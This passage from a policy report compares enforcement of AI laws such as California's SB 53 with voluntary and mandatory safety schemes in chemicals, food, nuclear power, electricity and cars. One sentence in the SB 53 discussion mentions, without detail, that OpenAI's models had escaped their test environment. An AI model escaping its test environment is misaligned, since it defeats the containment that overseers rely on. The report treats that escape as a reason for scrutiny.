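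The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had not done this for three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini found that the system cards for these models did not mention the tiers or include a section matching any of the four categories.

OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices matched legal requirements. OpenAI had published evaluations of the models under the Preparedness Framework, including the one that rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. For cyberattacks, readers arguably learned more from that rating than they would from a tier number.

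This defence is weaker for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment of that danger, so OpenAI cannot point to an equivalent result. If OpenAI assigned the tiers privately, it would need to explain why it had not published a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, which SB 53 also requires of large developers. If it never made the assessments, it would need to explain why it had not followed its own framework. The omission is striking because OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment only weeks before Astra's release.

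Even if California won, the penalty might be small. The maximum would be $3 million if a court counted one violation per release, or $12 million for twelve violations if it counted each of the four missing tiers separately. OpenAI could probably have avoided the dispute for far less by writing four short sections in each system card, so the missing tiers suggest an oversight or a disagreement about the law more than a decision to save money.

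Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was watching OpenAI closely, but by early December no lawsuit or finding of breach appeared to have followed. Prosecutors often investigate in private, so the lack of public action does not mean Bonta has cleared OpenAI or lost interest. But more than five months after the first alleged violation, the law had done the company no visible harm beyond bad publicity.

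### Speed, cost and the chance to object

| Use of power | Level | How soon did the developer act? | Known cost to the developer | How can the developer challenge it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order to Anthropic | 6 | Within hours | Two models offline for more than two weeks, then stricter filters | Private negotiation, or a difficult court case |
| Government request over GPT-5.6 | 3 | Before launch | A few weeks of restricted sales | It can refuse, but has no formal appeal |
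| EU requests for information | 5 | No change in safety practices publicly linked to them | Staff time, with fines possible later | A hearing before any fine, then the EU's Court of Justice |
| SB 53 allegations against OpenAI | 5 | No known change | Bad publicity | A defence in court if the attorney general sues |

The difference in cost is probably larger than the table suggests. The developer in the earlier example, with $30 billion in annual revenue, would lose about $74 million if an order cost it just 5 per cent of its sales for 18 days. That is six times the most California could collect for twelve violations, and the developer would lose it immediately instead of after a trial.

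The American cases also show that the levels can affect one another. A level 3 request that delayed GPT-5.6 had a more visible effect on OpenAI than two level 5 laws had, probably because officials had just imposed a level 6 order on a competitor. A request from a government that had never imposed such an order might have achieved much less.

These comparisons are partly unfair to the newer laws, because enforcers have had little time to use them. By early December, California's attorney general had had less than three months to act on the Midas Project's accusation, and the Commission had held its full powers for only four months. Competition and tax authorities often take years to finish a case. A large European fine in 2028 could still change how developers behave, and some may already be preparing for one.

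The slower procedures also protect companies and their customers from government mistakes. Anthropic had no hearing before it shut down Fable 5. If Anthropic's tests were right and other models on the market could do the same things, the order cut off hundreds of millions of people from a product for more than two weeks and did little to reduce the danger.

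## Statistical studies of voluntary and mandatory schemes in other industries

Few companies build frontier AI models, and most of them made similar promises at about the same time, so researchers cannot compare a large group of developers that made a commitment with a similar group that did not. They can make this comparison in the chemical and food industries, where many companies joined voluntary schemes, others did not, and governments collected figures on what the companies emitted or sold.

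As with the White House scores, members' results alone cannot show what a scheme achieved. The better studies compare how fast members and similar non-members improved, or test whether a trend shifted when the rules changed.

The schemes below range from a trade association's own code to a tax. None was designed for AI, so their places on the six-level scale are approximate.

| Scheme | What it asked of companies | Nearest level |
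|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, US chemical industry, from 1989 | Follow a trade association's codes | 1 |
| 33/50 programme, United States, 1991–95 | Promise the government to reduce releases of 17 chemicals | 2 |
| Self-policing under US clean air law | Promise to look for one's own violations | 2, on top of duties at level 5 |
| Pollution-planning laws in some US states | Write a plan to reduce pollution | 5 |
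| British salt targets, from 2003 | Move towards a government agency's targets | 2, with strong pressure |
| Public Health Responsibility Deal, England, from 2011 | Choose pledges and report progress | 2, with little pressure |
| British sugar programme, from 2016 | Cut the sugar in certain foods by 20 per cent | 2 |
| British soft drinks levy, from 2018 | Pay a tax on sugary drinks | 5 |

### Responsible Care without sanctions

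The American chemical industry created Responsible Care five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public tended to blame the whole industry for such disasters. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded by requiring all its members to adopt the scheme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. No government took part, so the scheme was close to level 1, although the association wrote the rules instead of each company writing its own.

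The codes specified which procedures members should have but not what results they should achieve. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), pointed out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association's policy was to expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled one.

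King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Their figures came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal register to which larger plants must report their emissions whether or not they belong to a scheme. They weighted emissions by toxicity, then compared each plant's total with the amount expected for its size and branch of the industry. Without this comparison, a maker of industrial gases, which emits little, would have seemed to perform better than a maker of artificial fibres simply because of what it produced.

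Members and non-members were reducing emissions at similar rates before the scheme began. After 1990, the non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while the members' rate rose by less than 2. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so a member could have advertised a large reduction while cutting emissions more slowly than its competitors.

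The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own record to remove permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But this test could detect a change only in companies that joined or left after 1990, and membership grew only from 130 to 160.

King and Lenox suggested that Responsible Care might also have drawn the attention of campaigners and others to companies outside the scheme, prompting those companies to improve. In that case, the scheme would have reduced pollution mainly among companies that never joined. A comparison of signatories and non-signatories could not distinguish this from a scheme that had no effect.

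### Why weak performers join

A voluntary scheme may appeal most to the companies with the worst records, a problem economists call adverse selection. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists it among the main challenges for industry schemes, along with free riding, in which a company shares the benefits but leaves the costs to others.

King and Lenox measured adverse selection directly. In 1990, companies were more likely to be members if their plants emitted more than expected for their size and sector, if they operated in dirtier sectors, or if they were larger or better known. King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. A well-known company has more to lose when the public blames the whole industry for one company's accident.

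Membership can protect a poor performer. If the company has an accident, it can tell a court or a journalist that it was following accepted practice. Membership also makes companies look alike, so outsiders find it harder to pick out the worst. This only works if outsiders cannot easily measure performance themselves.

There are more innocent explanations. A company with old equipment and few environmental staff has the most to learn from other members. King and Lenox also noted that members might have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

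Adverse selection makes it hard to judge a scheme by its members' results. If companies join because they find pollution unusually difficult to reduce, they will improve slowly even when the scheme helps them, and a simple comparison will make it look useless. If the joiners were about to install cleaner equipment anyway, the scheme will appear to have caused improvements that would have happened without it.

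Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant they were studying. For example, if Dow Chemical faced local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care would cost it less because it already had to do some of the work. If it joined, all of its plants would become members, including one in Louisiana that had faced no such pressure. The Louisiana plant's later emissions would give a fairer test of membership, because that plant's own circumstances had not led the company to join.

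In an early draft covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership did not reduce pollution relative to output on average, and some of their estimates showed an increase of 7 to 9 per cent. In the 2013 published version, which covered 3,278 plants, they found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the scheme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so this increase would offset nearly four years of that decline.

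The size of the increase is uncertain because it changed so much between versions. The method also assumes that plants owned by the same company do not share cleaner technology. If Dow used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up Louisiana, the local pressure would have affected both plants directly, and the comparison would no longer isolate the effect of membership. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tested this assumption statistically, but such tests cannot rule out every connection. They also had to use the number of employees as a rough substitute for output. Still, the two research teams used different methods, and neither found that membership reduced pollution.

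Responsible Care seems to have worked better against accidents. Estimates for the same years range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method. The larger figure would be a 69 per cent reduction. The wide range makes the size of the effect uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

The difference between the pollution and accident results fits Braithwaite's prediction that voluntary programmes will stop violations that cost the company money. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. The pollution evidence supports the cynical view that companies join for the reputation and behave no better, but members apparently did something useful about accidents that non-members did not.

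### What outside certification changed

Responsible Care later added the outside checks that its critics had asked for, but it still lacked a credible punishment for noncompliance. In 2002 the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that it would require independent auditors to certify every member's management system. Certification began in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. According to Tuck School of Business's account of the research, King has argued that effective schemes often use third parties to check compliance, and use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members.

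In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) tested the effect of third-party certification using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They used difference-in-differences, comparing how emissions changed after 2005 at members' plants and at plants outside the scheme. On average, they found no effect distinguishable from chance.

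Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used a similar method on 1,136 facilities over the same years. They found no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents either.

One likely reason is that the auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress. The standard set no limit on emissions, so a company with modest goals could pass if its paperwork was in order. The Illinois AI audits will have a similar limitation.

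Government regulation had also reduced what certification could add. An earlier draft by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of the scheme's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent in 2002. By 2005, the law required both members and non-members to do much of what was in the codes. Some members may also have prepared for their audits before 2005, and the comparison would have counted any improvement they made then as part of the old scheme.

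Outside audits may still work in some schemes. The same draft describes two studies of ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that also relies on outside auditors, in which certified facilities reduced pollution more than others did. Responsible Care modelled its certification on that standard. The results may differ because companies choose ISO 14001 individually, while the American Chemistry Council required all its members to be certified. Companies that choose certification may take an audit more seriously than those that only want to keep their membership.

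### The 33/50 programme

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to chief executives asking them to reduce releases of 17 toxic chemicals. Its 33/50 programme set national goals of a 33 per cent reduction by 1992 and a 50 per cent reduction by 1995, measured from 1988. About 1,300 of the roughly 8,100 invited companies agreed, but those 1,300 accounted for more than 60 per cent of the releases in 1988.

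This was a level 2 pledge. The EPA set no targets for individual companies and no penalties for refusing to join or dropping out. It offered participants technical information and good publicity, including certificates of appreciation for joining.

Releases of the 17 chemicals covered by the programme fell by 47 per cent between 1991 and 1995, and the EPA announced that it had reached its final goal a year early, according to *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011). But releases might have fallen without the programme. A drop of 47 per cent in four years is nearly 15 per cent a year. If other causes were already reducing releases by 10 per cent a year, they would account for a drop of 34 per cent over the same period, and at most 13 of the 47 percentage points would be due to the programme.

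The economists Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon concluded in 1999 that the programme had reduced pollution significantly. They studied chemical companies in its first years and allowed for possible differences between companies that joined and those that did not. In *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, Vidovic and Khanna (2007) examined companies from 19 groups of manufacturing industries and instead attributed the decline to a trend independent of the programme. They also found that the programme might have attracted some of the most polluting companies.

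The dispute is partly about time effects, which are adjustments for anything that affected all companies in a given year, such as a new federal rule or a cheaper substitute for a toxic solvent. Without them, a researcher may credit a pledge with changes that were happening at all companies. Innes and Sam (2008) explain that, according to the 2007 study, the programme's apparent effect vanishes once the calculation includes time effects.

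The choice of comparison group matters too. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied 2,034 facilities belonging to 197 companies that had all joined the programme. Facilities that had made their own commitment to the EPA did not reduce their releases more than those that had not. This is good evidence that a facility's own promise made little difference, but weaker evidence about the programme as a whole, because a company that had pledged to cut releases might also have cut them at facilities that had made no commitment of their own.

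Another study, by Bi and Khanna, also included facilities whose owners had never joined the programme, and found a significant reduction at the facilities that had committed themselves. The result may be different because the comparison group contained companies the programme had not influenced, or because those companies differed from participants in ways the calculation did not capture. Researchers have debated the question for more than two decades without settling it.

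The threat of regulation seems to have affected who joined. In separate studies by Bi and Khanna and by Gamper-Rabindran, plants were more likely to take part if officials had inspected them often or penalised them under the Clean Air Act. That fits Black's idea of coerced self-regulation, but only as an explanation of why companies sign. It also fits a more cynical explanation, that companies in trouble with inspectors joined because a certificate of appreciation would be useful to them.

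Reviews of many voluntary environmental programmes have been unenthusiastic. The magazine Resources (2007) summarised case studies, found no truly convincing evidence of dramatic environmental improvement, and concluded that voluntary programmes were hard to recommend where a government wanted major changes in behaviour. *Study* (2008), an article in the trade magazine Environmental Protection, describes research by Darnall and Sides that pooled nine earlier studies and found disappointing results. Darnall thought weak goals were part of the problem, since participants may have met a programme's requirements while companies outside it pursued more demanding goals of their own.

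### Promises to look for one's own violations

The EPA also encourages companies to police themselves. Under a 1995 policy, a facility that finds, reports and corrects its own violation can receive a lower penalty. The promise to look for violations is voluntary, but the rules are law, and an inspector may arrive at any time. An AI developer is in a similar position when it makes a public pledge on a subject that a statute already covers.

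An early paper by Toffel and Short found that facilities which committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, according to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008). Regulators also inspected them less. But the evidence for these effects was strong only at facilities that already had clean records, and the researchers found no evidence of improvement at facilities with a history of violations. A regulator that relaxed its scrutiny of every facility that made the commitment would therefore be trusting some that had not changed.

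Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied what makes companies keep a promise to regulate themselves, using data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions.

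The two findings seem to conflict, since inspections matter partly because they can lead to sanctions. The timing of the pressure may explain both. Suppose one plant promises to check its own emissions because its managers want to avoid violations, and another makes the same promise after officials threaten to prosecute it. The second plant may have wanted only to end the threat, which it does by signing. Regular inspections continue after that, so both plants have a reason to keep checking.

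Short and Toffel also suggest that threats can undermine a company's sense that it obeys because it ought to, which supports part of the prediction that heavy sanctions backfire. But every facility in the study was already subject to binding law, so this doesn't show that governments should do without sanctions. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation "cannot replace traditional deterrence-based enforcement". In Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else*, another scholar, Salzman, points to plenty of data suggesting that heavy sanctions improve compliance.

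The main weakness of the study is that officials do not threaten companies at random. They probably threaten those they already distrust, which might have broken their promises anyway. Short and Toffel found separately that facilities with poor records were less likely to follow through, but a record may not capture everything an inspector suspects. The finding on surveillance has a similar problem, since regulators also choose where to look. Even so, a promise appears more likely to change conduct when somebody checks it. The result does not show that the checker must be an official, and Short argues that activists can also provide surveillance.

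### Laws that require a plan

Few statistical studies examine anything like a publish-and-follow duty. The closest is probably *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007), which evaluates state pollution-prevention programmes. Several American states adopted laws requiring plants to study their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan for reducing it. Each plant decided what its plan should say, and most of the laws did not require it to follow the plan.

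Bennear found that plants in states that required planning reduced toxic releases more than plants in other states, although the advantage faded after some years. Managers who had to study their own waste may have found savings they would otherwise have missed. Those savings would run out once a plant had made the cheap improvements, which would explain why the effect did not last.

This is the most encouraging result for level 5 laws that leave the content to the company. It also runs against the cynical prediction that a duty to produce paperwork would change little at the plants. However, states that pass planning laws may also have stricter inspectors or more active environmental groups, and a comparison between states cannot remove all such differences. Compulsory planning also works best when the safer choice saves money. It would do less to persuade a plant to adopt a costly measure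 that benefited only its neighbours.

### Salt before and after the Responsibility Deal

Britain has run two versions of a voluntary salt programme, so researchers could study a change in pressure on companies while both versions remained voluntary. From 2003 the Food Standards Agency, a government body independent of ministers' departments, pressed manufacturers to use less salt. It set targets for dozens of types of food, monitored progress, and criticised companies that fell behind. Manufacturers also had reason to think legislation might follow if they did too little.

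In 2011 the government moved salt reduction into the Public Health Responsibility Deal, a partnership with industry. Companies chose which pledges to sign and reported on their own progress. The salt scheme was at level 2 both before and after the move, since neither version included a fine, but after it the government checked less and the threat of a law was more remote.

Laverty and colleagues (2019) used national surveys of salt in people's urine to compare trends in salt intake before and after the Responsibility Deal began. Urine tests are more reliable than asking people what they eat, because most dietary salt is already in food when people buy it. From 2003 to 2010, men's average daily intake fell by 0.20 grams a year and women's by 0.12. After the Deal began, the annual declines slowed to 0.11 grams for men and 0.07 for women.

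Men's daily salt intake fell by only 0.44 grams over four years at the later rate, compared with the 0.80 grams it would have fallen at the earlier rate. By the end, the average man was eating about a third of a gram more each day than he would have if the earlier trend had continued. Laverty and colleagues estimated that the slower progress led to about 9,900 extra cases of cardiovascular disease and 1,500 of stomach cancer in England between 2011 and 2018.

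These estimates assume that salt would have kept falling at the old rate. The decline might have slowed anyway, because manufacturers probably made the easiest cuts first and customers may notice further large cuts in foods such as bread and bacon. The study had no comparison group, such as a similar country that kept the stricter version, so it could not separate the effect of the new policy from the effects of other changes around 2011. The estimates of disease are even less certain because they also depend on a model of how salt affects health.

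With those reservations, the salt record supports the prediction that voluntary rules work when companies expect something worse to follow. Reputation alone does not easily explain the record, since manufacturers had reputations to protect under both versions. The record also does not fit the view that pledges are always empty, because intake fell steadily for years under a programme with no legal sanction. The published targets and the agency's monitoring may have mattered as much as the threat of a law, but this comparison cannot separate their effects because the government weakened all three together.

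### Sugar with and without a tax

Britain has used a voluntary programme to reduce sugar in food and a levy on sugary soft drinks, which allows a comparison of the two approaches. In 2016 the government asked food companies to cut the sugar in biscuits, cereals, yogurts and other products by 20 per cent by 2020. It published their progress but did not penalise companies that missed the target. That year it also announced the soft drinks levy, which took effect in April 2018. Producers initially paid 18 pence a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and 24 pence on those with 8 grams or more.

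Public Health England, the government agency that monitored both policies, reported in 2020 that average sugar content had fallen between 2015 and 2019 by 3.0 per cent in the foods and 43.7 per cent in the drinks. These averages give more weight to products that sell more.

Under the levy, a company that sold 10 million litres a year of a drink with 10 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres would owe £2.4 million. If it cut the sugar to 7 grams, it would owe £1.8 million, and below 5 grams it would owe nothing. Cutting the sugar to below 5 grams was therefore worthwhile if it cost less than £2.4 million a year, including any lost sales. A biscuit maker that ignored the voluntary 20 per cent target owed nothing and faced only a mention in a government report.

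The gap between the two reductions is 40.7 percentage points, but not all of it can be attributed to the levy, partly because sugar is easier to replace in drinks than in biscuits. A drinks company can use an artificial sweetener and change little else. In a biscuit, sugar also provides bulk and texture, and removing it may mean adding fat or flour. Many soft drinks already had a popular sugar-free version, so customers could switch without giving up fizzy drinks. Some producers had also begun to reduce sugar before the levy. If drinks would have lost 15 per cent of their sugar without the levy, its effect would be at most about 29 percentage points.

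Sugar reduction also varied widely among foods. Sugar in breakfast cereals and yogurts fell by about 13 per cent, more than four times the average for the voluntary programme but still well short of the target. Their makers, like those of the other foods in the programme, faced no levy, so part of the variation must come from the products, the customers or the companies.

Scarborough and colleagues (2020) made a closer comparison, between taxed drinks and exempt ones such as fruit juice. They tracked what British supermarkets sold from September 2015 to February 2019, before and after both the announcement and the start of the levy. By the end, the share of taxable drinks with more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres was 34 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier trend. Juice is still an imperfect match, since its sugar comes from the fruit, but this study accounts better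 for trends already under way.

Many producers changed their recipes in the two years between the announcement and the first payment. They were responding to a charge with a set date, a set rate and a threshold they could test their drinks against in their own laboratories. This fits the cost theory well, because a producer could hardly avoid the charge on a drink sold openly in supermarkets. It also fits the prediction that companies act when they believe a law is coming.

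The levy put a price on sugar but did not ban it, so each company could choose between changing its recipe and paying. Coca-Cola kept the sugar in its original cola.

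## Histories of industries that moved from voluntary rules to law

Histories of single industries can help explain why a government gives up on a voluntary scheme and what companies do once a law replaces it, which statistical comparisons seldom do. Each history is one case, however, in which several things changed at once. The five below cover nuclear power and electricity in the United States, cars and online disinformation in Europe, and the certification of American aircraft.

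### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In American nuclear power, the best-known success of self-regulation, the law came before the voluntary rules. Running a commercial reactor requires a level 6 permission, a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In March 1979 a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission recommended that the NRC set strict standards and that the industry "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set and police those standards. The companies had reason to hurry because, according to the National Academies, the NRC was considering stricter regulation of how they managed their plants.

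The companies also acted because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The standard history, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this shared risk. Congress had also tied the companies together financially through the Price-Anderson Act, which makes every reactor owner help pay for a serious accident at anyone's plant. Even so, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and it gained more authority only after a review by senior executives, according to slides published by CSIS.

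The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the methods of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011, while looking for a model for the oil industry. About 20 inspectors visit each site every two years. A third are permanent staff, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest work at other companies' plants and join for that one inspection. They spend two weeks on site and several more on preparation and review. INPO matches the industry's salaries, which public agencies usually cannot. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or about $950,000 for each of the country's 104 reactors.

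INPO grades every site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president reveals all the grades to the companies' chief executives in private, and anyone whose plant has earned a 4 must explain why on the spot. The industry's mutual insurer also charges less for plants with top grades. No company has ever tried to leave INPO, and one that did would have to show the insurer how it would replace INPO's oversight. Federal rules require plant owners to insure against the cost of cleaning up after an accident, so a company could not avoid the insurer's demands by going without cover.

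The industry's record improved greatly. The National Commission reported far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and collective radiation rates at about a sixth of their 1980s level. By the end of 2024 the median plant was available to produce more than 93 per cent of its possible output, according to INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*. These figures do not show how much of the improvement came from INPO, rather than from the NRC, which also became stricter after 1979, or from the owners' growing experience. Much of the improvement that self-regulation encouraged also saved companies money, as preventing accidents did in the chemical industry. An INPO executive told Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

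### How much of INPO's power came from the state

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is the usual example of INPO's power. In the National Commission's account, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant, and several top executives then lost their jobs because of INPO's criticism. The commission also wrote that an INPO grade of 5 triggers a shutdown.

A less flattering account appears in a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote in January 1988 to a director of the Philadelphia Electric Company, which ran the Peach Bottom plant. Austin (1988), an executive at the company, forwarded it to the NRC. INPO had found declining performance at the plant in December 1984 and gave it a 5 a year later, yet it kept running for more than a year after that. The NRC ordered it to close on 31 March 1987 after hearing that operators were sleeping on shift. That report came from General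 Electric engineers, not from INPO. The company had hired the engineers to make its control room more professional, and they had told its managers first, without success.

INPO had more influence after the shutdown. Pate's letter blamed the company's leadership as well as the operators, and INPO asked the chief executive to send copies to the insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC. By March the company had announced that he would retire (the NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update*, 1988). But by then the plant had been idle for nearly a year under a federal order, and state regulators had told the company to cut its electricity rates by $37 million a year until it reopened, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The NRC did not allow the plant to restart until April 1989 (the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut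 for Napping*). INPO probably helped decide who lost their jobs, but the government closed the plant and kept it closed.

INPO sometimes got results without an order. In its first 15 years, it persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. It is hard to say how voluntary those decisions were, because INPO had the NRC behind it. INPO's own strongest sanction is to suspend a member, but if it learns that a company has broken federal rules and not reported it, it makes sure the NRC finds out. A manager who argued with INPO's inspectors therefore risked an inspection by the NRC, which could close the plant.

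GAO's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, found no evidence that the NRC used INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, of which it carried out about 6,000 a year. The NRC had made one earlier exception, in 1982, when it cut a special type of management inspection from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing something similar and more thorough.

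GAO was more critical of INPO's secrecy. On about 12 occasions in two years, the NRC chose not to issue a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. Unlike the NRC's notices, INPO's are not public, so plant owners learned of the problem but people living near the plants did not. INPO argued that staff would be less candid if their words might appear in a newspaper. That is plausible, but the secrecy leaves outsiders unable to judge whether INPO is too lenient with the companies that fund it, a concern the Union of Concerned Scientists has raised.

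INPO on its own belongs at level 1, since the industry pays for it and can change its rules, but the plants it oversees also operate under a level 6 licence. Its work on training is closer to level 4, because federal rules require plants to train their staff properly. The NRC checks this either by confirming that INPO's accrediting board has approved a plant's training programme or by inspecting the programme directly.

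Neither INPO nor the government regulator caught every problem. Both had been inspecting the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years when workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

Self-regulation has worked less well where no regulator backed it. The National Commission gave two examples. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission began letting large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies had opposed regulation of coal ash and relied on their own voluntary plan instead. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. Ellis, a former head of INPO, described self-regulation in his slides as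 "not perfect and not sufficient".

INPO's membership may soon show how much INPO depends on the state. Every company with a reactor licence belongs to it, but Camacho reported that by April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined its scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors. The NRC was meanwhile planning fewer inspections. Its chairman justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and he also called INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". State oversight and INPO could both weaken if the NRC inspects less because it trusts INPO and new companies then stay out of INPO because they face less oversight.

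### Electricity before and after the 2003 blackout

The American electricity industry adopted voluntary rules after one major blackout, and the rules became mandatory after another. In 1965 a failure in the north-east left 30 million people without power for up to 13 hours. The industry responded in June 1968 by founding the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) to write reliability standards and audit compliance, according to POWER's *Mandatory reliability rules are coming. Are you ready to comply?*. NERC could not fine anyone, so its standards were at level 1.

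On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit eight states and the Canadian province of Ontario, affecting up to 50 million people (U.S. Department of Energy, *The August 14, 2003 Blackout One Year Later*, 2004). It began in Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had let trees grow too close to its high-voltage lines. The lines sagged into the branches and failed one after another, while a software fault silenced the control room alarms. The official inquiry report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* (2004), concluded that the companies could have prevented the blackout. CBS News reported the inquiry's finding that FirstEnergy and others had largely ignored many of the industry's voluntary rules. The inquiry's first recommendation was to make those rules mandatory.

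Incentives explain why some companies neglected the voluntary rules. A utility pays the full cost of trimming its trees, but most of the people who lose power in a cascading failure are other companies' customers. Braithwaite's account of voluntary programmes predicts trouble in this situation.

NERC had already turned its loose operating policies into 90 measurable standards, which took effect in April 2005 but were still voluntary (NERC). That August, Congress passed the Energy Policy Act, which made reliability standards binding. Under the act, an industry body writes the standards, and once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, either can enforce them (FERC). FERC's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006) set out the requirements for that body, and the agency then chose NERC. This arrangement is Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation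 applied to a whole industry, and it belongs at level 5.

The first 83 mandatory electric reliability standards took effect on 4 June 2007, and penalties followed two weeks later, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 4*. The maximum was $1 million a day (Reliable Plant's *Compliance to electric reliability standards now mandatory*). Unlike a single fine, a daily penalty discourages stalling because it keeps growing. A company that left trees dangerously close to a power line for 90 days could owe $90 million, probably far more than the trimming would have cost. NERC's president, Rick Sergel, said that voluntary guidelines had "worked very well to a point, but they were not enough" (ElectricNet (2007)).

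Regulators enforced the mandatory standards. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a blackout the year before. It is less certain that the law made the grid more reliable. North America does not appear to have had another blackout on the scale of 2003, but the two largest were 38 years apart, so nineteen years without a third would be unsurprising even if the standards had no effect.

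Cold-weather protection for Texas power plants gives better evidence, because it stayed voluntary after a failure. In February 2011 freezing weather disabled plants in the state, and federal and NERC staff recommended that owners protect their equipment against the cold. In February 2021 a longer freeze disabled plants again, more than 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, and the state counted 246 deaths. Mandatory cold-weather standards took effect in 2023. They might not have prevented the 2021 outages, since frozen gas supplies also failed and NERC's standards do not cover gas wells. But specific advice, given after a similar failure ten years earlier, had not led many owners to protect their plants adequately.

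### The carmakers' promise on carbon dioxide

Europe set legal limits on carbon dioxide from cars after carmakers missed a voluntary target, not after a disaster. In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, about a quarter less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean carmakers promised the same by 2009. This was a level 2 pledge, and the Commission threatened to consider a law if the industry fell short. Governments collected emissions figures for every new car they registered, so anyone could follow the industry's progress.

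The pledge set one average for a whole association and no targets for individual companies. Suppose two carmakers sell equal numbers of cars, with emissions of 170 grams for the first and 150 for the second. If the first does nothing, the second must cut its figure to 110 to bring their average to 140, and it has little reason to do so on a rival's behalf.

The average new car in the EU emitted about 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre in 1995 and 154 in 2008. This fall of 32 grams was about 70 per cent of the 46-gram cut the industry had promised, but not all of it was due to the promise. Buyers were switching to diesel cars, which emit less, partly because many governments taxed diesel fuel more lightly than petrol. Between 2000 and 2007 average emissions fell by only about 1.2 per cent a year.

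In February 2007, with failure almost certain, the Commission announced that it would legislate. The 2009 regulation set an average of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and moved the rule from level 2 to level 5. It gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars. A company that missed its target paid €5 per car for the first gram over, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. A carmaker that sold a million cars and missed by five grams would owe €235 million.

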